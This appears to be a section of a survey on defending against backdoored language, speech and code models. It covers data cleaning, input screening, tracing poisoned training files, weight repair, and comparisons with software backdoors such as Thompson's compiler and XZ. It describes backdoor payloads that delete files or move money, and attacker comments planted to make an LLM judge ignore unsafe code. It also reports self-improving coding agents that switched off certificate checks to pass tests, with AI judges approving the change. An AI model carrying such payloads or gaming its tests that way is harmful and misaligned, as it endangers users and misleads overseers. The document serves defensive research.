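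Jane Street warned of similar mistakes in its update. Greeting the models as "Claude", for instance, could make them identify themselves as Anthropic's assistant, but this is a known quirk of DeepSeek models and not a planted backdoor.

Such quirks can appear every time, so repeating a test doesn't rule them out. It helps more to change one detail at a time and to try the same prompt on a model that shouldn't have the backdoor. The second entrant's best candidate for the second model reliably changed its output format, but failed this check because the first model reacted the same way.

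## Screening inputs, tracing training data and retraining

Jane Street's puzzle showed how hard it is to find a trigger, even for people who know a model has one. Developers can defend a model without finding the trigger. They can remove suspicious examples before training, check each input while the model is in use, trace a harmful output back to the training data, or change the weights until the backdoor stops working.

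### Spectral signatures in training data

Poisoned examples share a trigger and a payload, so a model trained on them tends to represent them in a similar way. The spectral signatures method, which comes from image recognition, uses this similarity to pick them out. The developer first trains a trial model on the suspect data and records R(x), the list of numbers with which that model represents example x. Subtracting the average list, R̄, leaves a table with one row per example. Singular value decomposition then finds v, the direction in which the rows vary most, and each example gets a score:

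```
score(x) = ( (R(x) − R̄) · v )²
```

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains the real model on the rest. The usual rule is to remove 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker might have planted, so some clean data is removed too.

The method works only if the poisoned examples cause much of the variation in the table. Suppose they make up a share ε of the data, and their average representation lies at a distance D from that of the clean examples. In the direction between the two averages, they add:

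```
variance = ε · (1 − ε) · D²
```

At ε = 10% this is 0.09·D², but at 1% it is about 0.01·D². Ordinary differences between programs, such as length, may then produce more variance and determine v. Researchers who work on code therefore usually score examples on the ten strongest directions instead of one.

Le and colleagues ran nine attacks on a code summariser, all of which succeeded 100% of the time without a defence. They tried 28 settings of the method. The table shows the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining with the usual setting and with the best of the 28.

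| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in every example | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 28.1% | 100% / 42.1% |
| Varied according to a template | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.3% | 100% / 99.0% |
| Adapted to each program | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39.0% / 13.7% |

The second figure in each cell is better than a developer could expect, because Le and colleagues chose the best setting after measuring the attack success rate for all of them, which requires the trigger. They recommend a measure that takes less computation, the share of the remaining examples that are clean, but calculating it requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

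The best number of directions depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, using ten or more directions cut the attack success rate to 10.8% on average, while using one to three left it at 97.8%. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Removing most of the poisoned examples may not be enough. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the best cleaning for the identical trigger left only 0.17% of the remaining examples poisoned, but the backdoor still worked 28% of the time. The good results at 1% poisoning also didn't fully carry over to Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion weights, where the identical trigger still worked every time after cleaning.

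Poison in pretraining data can be far rarer than that, as in the 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues, and would add almost nothing to the variance. Spectral signatures therefore work better on a small fine-tuning dataset.

### Disturbing the audio

A company that uses someone else's speech model usually can't inspect the training data, but it can check each recording before acting on the model's output. Two defences go further than a voice activity detector by altering the recording and checking how the output changes.

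*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), the online version of a 2024 conference paper, adapts STRIP, a method from image recognition. It mixes each recording with other clips at a tenth of the recording's power. The model then gives varied or uncertain answers if the recording is normal. If the recording contains a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer with high confidence, so the entropy of its predictions stays low. Xin and Lv set the entropy threshold using 1,000 clean recordings.

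The tests covered small networks that recognise ten spoken commands or digits. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean recordings, SpeechGuard missed less than 1% of triggered recordings in one network and 2.6% to 10% in the other. When Xin and Lv lowered the false alarm rate to 1%, SpeechGuard missed up to 16.1% of triggered recordings.

SpeechGuard then tries to clean the flagged recordings so that users don't have to repeat themselves. It divides a recording into small cells by time and frequency, and a trained network silences the cells where the trigger is stronger than the speech. This reduced the attack success rate from about 98% or more to below 10%, roughly what guessing among ten words would give. The models recognised 61% to 95% of the cleaned words correctly. Recognition was worst with a random-noise trigger, which covers so many frequencies that removing it also removes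 much of the speech.

Xin and Lv assume that the trigger is the same in every recording and lies mostly outside the frequencies of speech. Their "ultrasonic" trigger was a 6 kHz tone, which people can hear. They trained the cleaning network on 100 triggered recordings and their clean counterparts. A company that knows nothing about the trigger may find such pairs hard to obtain.

#### Adding milder disturbances

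Some triggers, such as a room's echo or an emotional tone of voice, don't survive mixing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, noticed that small changes to the audio often break these triggers too. Adding a little noise or echo, or slightly changing the speed, leaves the words and the speaker recognisable, so a model should give the same answer as before. If the change breaks a trigger, the answer switches from the payload to the correct one.

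STEP therefore looks for answers that change too little under strong disturbances or too much under mild ones. It queries the model 26 times per recording, 11 times with mild changes and 15 times with other speech mixed in. A detector trained only on clean recordings then flags unusual patterns. Unlike SpeechGuard, STEP needs only the model's final answers, not their probabilities.

The main test used seven types of trigger against a model that recognises 251 speakers. The detector rated a randomly chosen triggered recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 97.92% of the time. Its equal error rate averaged 4.54%. This is the error rate when the share of triggered recordings it misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags. The next table gives this rate for three of the triggers.

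| Trigger | Strong disturbances only | Mild disturbances only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 0.94% | 17.47% | 0.51% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 45.30% | 6.60% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 43.91% | 6.56% | 7.53% |

Strong disturbances alone detect emotion and echo triggers little better than chance. Combining both kinds of disturbance slightly worsens the results for these triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger needs both.

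An error rate of 4.54% is still high for a busy service. If one recording in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector at that setting would catch about 95 of the 100 triggers in every million recordings but raise about 45,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

STEP also worked on sound played through the air. The team played triggered recordings over a loudspeaker in a meeting room and captured them with three phones, producing 180 recordings. STEP detected every one in which the trigger still worked. It was less accurate for two simple networks that recognise command words, with equal error rates of 10.6% and 11.7%.

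Wang and colleagues tested STEP only on models that choose from a fixed set of answers. A speech recogniser's transcript can change by one word or by many, so the method would need a measure of how similar two transcripts are. One person's natural voice may also be a difficult trigger for STEP to detect. In the tests by Krčo and colleagues, this trigger mostly kept working despite noise and echo, so mild disturbances would probably not expose it.

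### From a bad completion to the files that taught it

Some payloads will get past every check. *CodeTracer*, the system described in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, traces a bad completion that a user has reported to the training files responsible. To use it, a company needs its full fine-tuning dataset but no record of how the weights changed during training.

CodeTracer has three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the bad completion and writes a "fingerprint". This describes the flaw in general terms, lists other ways of writing it and copies out the unsafe lines.
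2. A smaller model converts those lines, c, and every function d_i in a training file into lists of numbers. The file's score is the similarity of its closest function, so an attacker can't hide an unsafe function by putting it in a long file:

```
score(file) = max over i of cos( f(c), f(d_i) )
```

3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 highest-scoring files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

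The researchers tested CodeTracer on a CodeGen model fine-tuned on 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, which needs several copies of each example. Across eight attacks and three security flaws, CodeTracer missed at most about 3% of the poisoned files. Each case took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Removing the traced files lowered the attack success rate from 17–89% to 3% or less. The method also remained effective when the attacker padded unsafe functions with unrelated code or added comments telling the judge to ignore them.

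CodeTracer's reported false positive rate of 0.00 understates the problem of false alarms. It wrongly flagged 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean files per case, a rate small enough to round to zero. But with 20 poisoned files and 40 false alarms, only a third of the flagged files are poisoned.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt. The three flaws, which include switching off certificate checks and opening a network service to every connection, are also common in non-malicious code. A low false positive rate therefore means little unless the clean files include plenty of such code. The third stage can't remove this doubt, because GPT-4.1 judges whether a file contains the flaw, and an accidental flaw can look the same as a planted one.

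How much this matters depends on what the company does next. Deleting 40 harmless files from 80,000 does almost no damage, and the model may have learned the same flaw from a file with an honest mistake anyway. Accusing the people who wrote those files would be much more serious. An attacker could even submit a false report to frame someone else, so the researchers suggest that a person review reports before the company acts on them.

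### Fine-tuning on clean data and pruning

Someone who has only downloaded a model has no training files to search and must change the weights instead. The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, which removed speaker-activated backdoors from Whisper but often failed to remove them from Qwen2.5-Omni, and only weakened the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, and a backdoored model already handles them well, so training on them may barely affect the backdoor. Microsoft warned in a February 2026 post on its scanner that standard safety training can also leave a backdoor in place.

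In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of removing backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. They planted five types of backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with fine-tuning data for four ordinary tasks. Before any repair, the attack success rate was 91% to 99%. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at 78% to 99%. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that seem connected to a backdoor and then fine-tunes the rest, left it at 91% to 99%.

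Pruning works better if the defender can first identify the right neurons. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for tokens that act like a trigger when added to harmful requests, then remove the neurons most involved in the response. Across six open-weight models, removing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, for example from 70% to below 3.5%. The models kept 97% of their normal performance on average.

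The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because variants also worked in these models. It relies on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it suits a backdoor that switches off refusals. A backdoor that adds a security flaw to ordinary code would probably need a different search.

### Patching a model after one reported failure

Patcher, from the same research group as CodeTracer, repairs the model using a single reported failure. The defender needs the model's weights, the prompt and harmful response from the report, and about 300 clean examples, half of them harmful requests.

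The first step estimates which words in the prompt caused the response. If the response consists of tokens t_1, t_2 and so on, and e_i is the list of numbers representing prompt token i, Patcher calculates:

```
L   = −Σ_j log p( t_j | prompt, earlier tokens )
S_i = ‖ ∂L / ∂e_i ‖
```

L is low when the model assigns the harmful response a high probability. S_i measures how strongly a small change to token i would affect that probability, and it tends to be high for trigger tokens. Patcher splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. This method found 90% to 98% of the trigger tokens, and 81% to 91% of the tokens it selected were part of the trigger.

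The second step trains the model to refuse other harmful requests, both with and without the recovered tokens inserted. Two more terms in the training loss penalise changes to the model's predictions on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the trigger. After this training, the attack success rate was at most 5% in every Llama test, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by no more than five percentage points.

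Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using a task in which the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative.

| Training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| No requests containing the recovered trigger | 88–96% | 92–93% |
| No penalty for changing other behaviour | 1–5% | 49% |

The second row helps explain why ordinary safety training can fail. The model was trained to refuse harmful requests, but the backdoor survived because none of the training requests contained the trigger. Without the penalties, the training removed the backdoor but left the model no better than chance at judging reviews.

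Patcher also worked on a coding model that, after the trigger, wrote code to delete the user's files before giving the correct program. But it depends on someone noticing the failure. The agents in *SilentCall* uploaded passwords without mentioning it, so a user might have nothing to report. If a model has two separate triggers, one repair may remove only the stronger one. When Gao and colleagues tested this, they needed a second round and a report that contained both triggers. An input-length trigger would probably defeat Patcher's first step, because no particular word activates the payload.

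### Planting a second backdoor in an agent

A defender who has neither a trigger nor a reported failure can plant a backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. The backdoors they tried to remove had triggers that included place names, languages and a formal writing style, and payloads that included deleting files and transferring money.

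Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload. A defender should therefore choose a harmless payload for the second backdoor, in case the next step fails. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived unchanged.

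The next step, training away the second backdoor, removed most of the remaining backdoors. One version taught the agent to just do the user's task when the known trigger appeared, which brought the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Another taught the agent to say it had noticed the trigger and refuse the harmful action, which worked in 14 of 18 runs.

Backdoors planted together were harder to remove. When a model had two to four of them, planting another erased only about 36%. Training the new one away then brought 19 of the 21 original backdoors below 5%. Even when Huang and colleagues assumed the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained it away directly, 8 of 60 measurements of the other backdoors stayed above 5%.

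The original backdoors may have been unusually easy to disrupt because the team trained its agents to announce that they had recognised a trigger, with the same announcement for all triggers of a given type. A real attacker would leave out these announcements, and could also design the backdoor to survive later fine-tuning. Internal measurements suggested that one repaired model still recognised the original trigger, although it no longer carried out the payload.

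The table summarises what each defence needs and where it is likely to fail. "Probably" marks a judgement based on how the method works rather than on a direct test.

| Defence | Access needed | Triggers it catches | Triggers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | All training data | Code triggers in about 1% of a small dataset | Many code triggers at 5% or 10%; probably very rare ones |
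| SpeechGuard | The model's probabilities and clean recordings | Added sounds that dominate the answer | Probably emotion, room echo and other changes to the whole recording |
| STEP | The model's answers and clean recordings | Added sounds, emotion and room echo | Some of each type; probably one person's natural voice |
| CodeTracer | All fine-tuning data and a reported bad completion | Any trigger whose payload is recognisably unsafe code | Triggers added by editing weights, or whose payload nobody reports |
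| Clean fine-tuning | Weights and clean data | One person's voice in Whisper | Many phrases in language models; often one person's voice in Qwen2.5-Omni |
| Targeted pruning | Weights, harmful and harmless requests | Phrases that switch off refusals | Probably triggers for insecure code or hidden actions |
| Patcher | Weights, one reported failure and about 300 clean examples | Words and phrases in the reported prompt | A second trigger missing from the report; probably input length |
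| Planting and removing a second backdoor | Weights and example agent tasks | Most single triggers tested in one 8-billion-weight agent | Some triggers planted together; probably those designed to survive fine-tuning |

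## How learned triggers compare with backdoors in ordinary software

Programmers dealt with hidden triggers long before anyone trained a model to react to one. Three cases from ordinary software, involving a compiler, a compression library and voice apps, help show which existing protections also work for models.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary, the file of instructions that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he had altered a Unix compiler so that, when it recognised the source code of the login program, it produced a binary that accepted an extra password. Thompson could then log in as any user.

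Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this rule, so Thompson added a second one, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both rules into the compiled program. He compiled this version, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted both rules from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source code with the official compiler got another backdoored compiler.

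Thompson's attack has two triggers. A pattern in the source code makes the compiler insert a backdoor into the login program, and a password activates it. Thompson concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, can't protect people from untrusted code. According to thaliaarchi's notes *Trusting Trust*, he actually carried out the attack internally, and someone noticed because the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

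David A. Wheeler later proposed a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. A tester compiles the clean source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the official binary has no backdoor, the final file should match it exactly.

### The XZ backdoor

In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that logging in to a test system over SSH, a standard way to reach remote servers, used too much processor time. Even a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the delay to a library from the compression software XZ Utils.

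The attacker hid most of the backdoor in the project's public repository, in files that looked like test data for the compression software. The script that activated these files was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions use to build their packages. It did nothing unless someone was building such a package for a common type of processor. Freund thought this condition was probably meant to hinder investigators.

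Once installed, the backdoor replaced a function that the SSH server uses to check a user's key. Freund had not yet worked out what the new code checked for, but later analysis showed that it ran commands only from requests signed with the attacker's private key. Nobody else could use or test it, as with the signature-based model backdoors described earlier. The affected versions had reached few finished Linux releases when Freund published his warning.

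The backdoor caused the delay by searching the server's memory for the function it was meant to replace. A backdoor in a model's weights would not cause such a delay, because the model does the same calculations for each token whatever the values of its weights.

### Voice apps changed after approval

Amazon lets other companies add voice apps, called skills, to Alexa. The developer registers phrases that users might say and the "intent" that each phrase expresses. Alexa sends the matching intent to the developer's server, which generates the response. Amazon reviews each skill before publishing it. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, found that developers needed a new review to change the registered phrases but could change the server's code without one.

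A dishonest developer could therefore register an intent that the app doesn't use during the review, then start using it afterwards. The team demonstrated this with its own trip planner. After Amazon approved it, the team changed the server code so that the app offered to text users their itinerary and asked for their phone numbers. Ruhr-Universität Bochum, where some of the researchers worked, reported that Amazon had confirmed some of the problems and was working on countermeasures.

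Amazon now also tests apps after publication. For *Alexa, is the skill always safe?* (2024), Le, Zhao and colleagues published three harmless apps and then changed them to ask for personal information they didn't need. Amazon removed all three about a week later. But the testing was periodic, and another altered app stayed in the store for several months until the team took it down.

Developers may still be able to change the server code behind a certified Alexa skill without a new review. Amazon's *Submit Alexa Skills for Certification*, updated in October 2025, says developers can't edit a live skill's configuration and must submit new versions for certification. It advises them to test changes to server code separately, but doesn't mention a review of those changes.

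The newer Alexa+ has similar arrangements. In July, Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) announced a feature, then still in preview, that let companies connect their own servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give language models outside tools. Amazon must certify each add-on and will suppress any that later fall below its standards, according to its *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons*. Amazon's developer guide (2026) explains that Alexa+ updates its information about an add-on's tools only when the developer redeploys the add-on. This makes it harder to change a tool's description unnoticed, but the server behind the tool can still start returning different answers.

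### A point-by-point comparison

| | Thompson's compiler | XZ Utils | Alexa voice app | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates the payload | An exact password | A valid signature | Any wording that Alexa matches to the intent | Often an approximate match |
| Where the rule is | The compiler's binary | Release archives and fake test files | The developer's server | The model's weights |
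| Record of who added it | None in the clean source | Changes logged under one account | A developer account | Usually none |
| How to remove it | Rebuild with a clean compiler | Install a clean version | Remove the app | Restore clean weights, or retrain with uncertain results |
| Payload after the trigger | Every time | Every time, under the right conditions | Whatever the server sends | With some probability |

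A software backdoor that requires an exact password or signature almost never activates by accident. Models with learned triggers often respond to fragments of the trigger or to similar phrases, which gives testers partial clues. The voice app is an exception among the software cases because Alexa has to recognize the same request in different wordings.

An ordinary program that checks a password must contain instructions for doing so, and an expert with the binary can find them. They aren't always easy to read. Thompson's source code contained no trace of them, the XZ attacker disguised them, and Amazon can't see code on a developer's own server. Still, within weeks of noticing the first odd symptoms, Freund had identified the function that the XZ backdoor replaced. A model's weights contain no such instructions for checking a trigger. Comparing them with the original weights can reveal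 which neurons Lazarus edited, but not directly the trigger.

The XZ repository also recorded which account made each change. Freund could list the commits (logged changes) that added the fake test files, and others that tried to fix crashes caused by the backdoor. He concluded that the person behind the account was probably involved, although someone else could have taken it over. Training data usually has no comparable log. A developer may know which website a document came from without knowing who wrote it, and the weights don't record which documents the model learned a rule from.

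Removing a backdoor from software can also take more than deleting a line, as Thompson's compiler shows, but installing a clean binary gets rid of it. A developer who retrains a model can't be sure the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger, because a weakened backdoor and a missing one look the same in ordinary tests.

Probability makes it harder to prove that a backdoor exists. Without the trigger formatting, the poisoned model built by Tran and colleagues left out input checks in 5.8% of real programs, compared with 3.4% for the original model. A tester who knows the trigger will see the payload after a few attempts, but one who doesn't has to distinguish these two rates. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of programs needed from each model is:

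```
n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.058 × 0.942 + 0.034 × 0.966] / (0.058 − 0.034)²
  ≈ 1,200
```

Even then, the tester would know only that one model writes slightly worse code. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers more repeatable, but a small change in the prompt can still make the payload appear or disappear.

### Whether a poisoned model could infect its successors

Thompson compared part of his method to learning. He had to define a new symbol for his compiler only once, because each later version could get the definition from the previous binary. A code model might pass on a backdoor in a similar way. It would write poisoned code, programmers would publish that code, and a developer would use it to train the next model.

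Researchers have tested parts of this loop separately. Poisoned models write insecure code, and poisoned code files can plant triggers in new models. But for the backdoor to reproduce, the next model must see enough examples that contain both the trigger and the payload. Their number is roughly:

```
poisoned examples = M × q × s × f
```

M is the number of files the model writes that people publish, q is the share of those files that contain the trigger, s is the attack success rate, and f is the share of poisoned files that survive code review and data filtering. Suppose people publish 10 million such files, one in 100,000 contains the trigger, the attack succeeds 90% of the time, and half the poisoned files survive. The next model's training data then contains 45 poisoned examples, or 450 if the trigger is ten times as common. For comparison, Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents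 to plant their gibberish payload during pretraining.

A trigger rare enough to avoid discovery may therefore be too rare to reproduce. One aimed at a single company may be even harder to reproduce, because most of the affected code may stay private. Ordinary insecure code could spread more easily, but the next model might then write it without any trigger. Thompson's compiler avoided these problems by inserting an exact copy of its rules every time. A model that deliberately wrote poisoned examples for its successor would be closer to Thompson's compiler, but none of the experiments described here demonstrates that.

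#### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The closest experiment is in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026), which studied three coding agents that repeatedly test themselves and then rewrite their own instructions or tools. The experiment does not involve the training data, and the weights of the underlying language model never change.

The researchers gave the agents five tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. Every test server had a certificate that a secure program would reject, so an agent could pass only by switching off certificate checks. Without these checks, an attacker can impersonate a website. After the agents had gone through several rounds of self-improvement, the researchers gave them ten new tasks, three times each, with nothing to suggest that the checks should be off.

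Two of the agents, SICA and Hyperagents, switched off the checks in all 30 solutions in every run. The third, the Darwin Gödel Machine, did so with one language model but not with two others, and only after the researchers changed its instructions to encourage reusable code. Agents that had practised on servers with valid certificates never switched off the checks.

Roesner and Kohno then let one affected version of each agent continue to improve itself on different tasks. The table shows how many of 30 new solutions still lacked the checks.

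| Tasks used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version of those tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to undo the attack | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A harmful habit can therefore persist after its source is gone, as in Thompson's compiler. The agents kept an instruction or tool because the new tasks gave them little reason to remove it, whereas the compiler copied a hidden rule into each new version of itself. The agents' instructions were also in readable English, so a reviewer could have found them.

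Automated reviewers did not reliably reject harmful changes. SICA uses three language-model judges, and in the runs with one model, all three endorsed switching off the checks. When the researchers added a security reviewer, it approved the harmful change in the first round and demanded a safer version in the second.

This experiment shows that poisoned tests can affect later versions of an agent. It provides no evidence that a backdoor can pass from one model's weights to the next through published code, and that idea remains conjecture.

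### Signatures and provenance records

Developers can sign model weights as well as programs, so users can check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any size or format. The tool is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In the related file format, one signature covers a list of all the model's files (OpenSSF, 2025).

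Some large companies had adopted model signing by 2026. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue, and OpenSSF describes an experiment that tied models on the sharing site Kaggle to their authors' identities. Apparently no one has published a figure for the share of public models that are signed.

A signature, like the hash check described earlier, can expose an altered copy but doesn't show that the official model is safe. Google (2025) notes that the guarantee depends on a trustworthy training system, and a poisoned web page can cause harm even when that system is secure. A dishonest publisher can also sign a backdoored model. In the XZ case, Liguori (2024) warned on the same mailing list that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key, so even older releases were suspect.

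Provenance records go further by listing how a model was made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined these records for compressed models in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 198 collections with suitable files, none recorded the compiler, processor type and related settings used to make the files. The GGUF format has no field for these settings, so publishers would have to record them elsewhere. Only 19 collections gave the version of the conversion program, and the original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148.

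#### Rebuilding a model to check it

Such records let someone else repeat the process and compare the results, which programmers call a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai cite a figure of over 96% for the share of packages that are reproducible in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution. A reproducible build of XZ that started from the repository could have exposed a mismatch between the repository and the release archives.

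Compressed models can be reproducible too. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they matched one exactly. After they added two missing details, seven of the eight matched on a common type of PC processor. One detail was how strongly the publisher had compressed each part of the model. The other was whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single steps, which changes how the results are rounded. Switching this merging off raised one model's perplexity only slightly, from 10.744 to 10.750.

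An exact match is important because a small difference could be either harmless rounding or tampering. In one test, statistics meant to tell the two apart did not detect a targeted edit to the weights.

Rebuilding a compressed file checks only the compression. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a correct rebuild will copy it. The check also can't stop an attack in which a model behaves well until someone compresses it, because the compression itself is done correctly. Repeating the whole training process would be far more expensive and would not expose a backdoor learned from poisoned examples, because a perfect repeat would learn the same backdoor. An independent rebuild could expose Thompson's backdoor because his binary did not match its clean source, whereas a model trained on poisoned examples does match its training data.

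### Code review, least privilege and sandboxing

Line-by-line review doesn't work on a model's weights, because no line states the trigger rule. It still works on the code around a model, on an agent's instructions and tools, and on programs that a model writes. Malware scanners also miss learned triggers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that only Hugging Face, among the model-sharing sites it studied, had active, documented scanning.

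Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs, carries over better. The SSH server did not need XZ's compression library, but Debian and several other distributions had modified the server to work with another system component that loaded the library. An unmodified server would not have been exposed in this way. A coding agent that only edits text doesn't need passwords or unrestricted internet access. Limiting access restricts what the payload can do, even if nobody knows the trigger.

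A sandbox is useful for the same reason, provided it also controls network traffic. JFrog built a backdoored model that sent a secret out of its sandbox. Neither measure helps when the payload misuses access the system needs for its normal work. A banking assistant must be able to transfer money, so a false transcript can cause a transfer without breaking any access rule.
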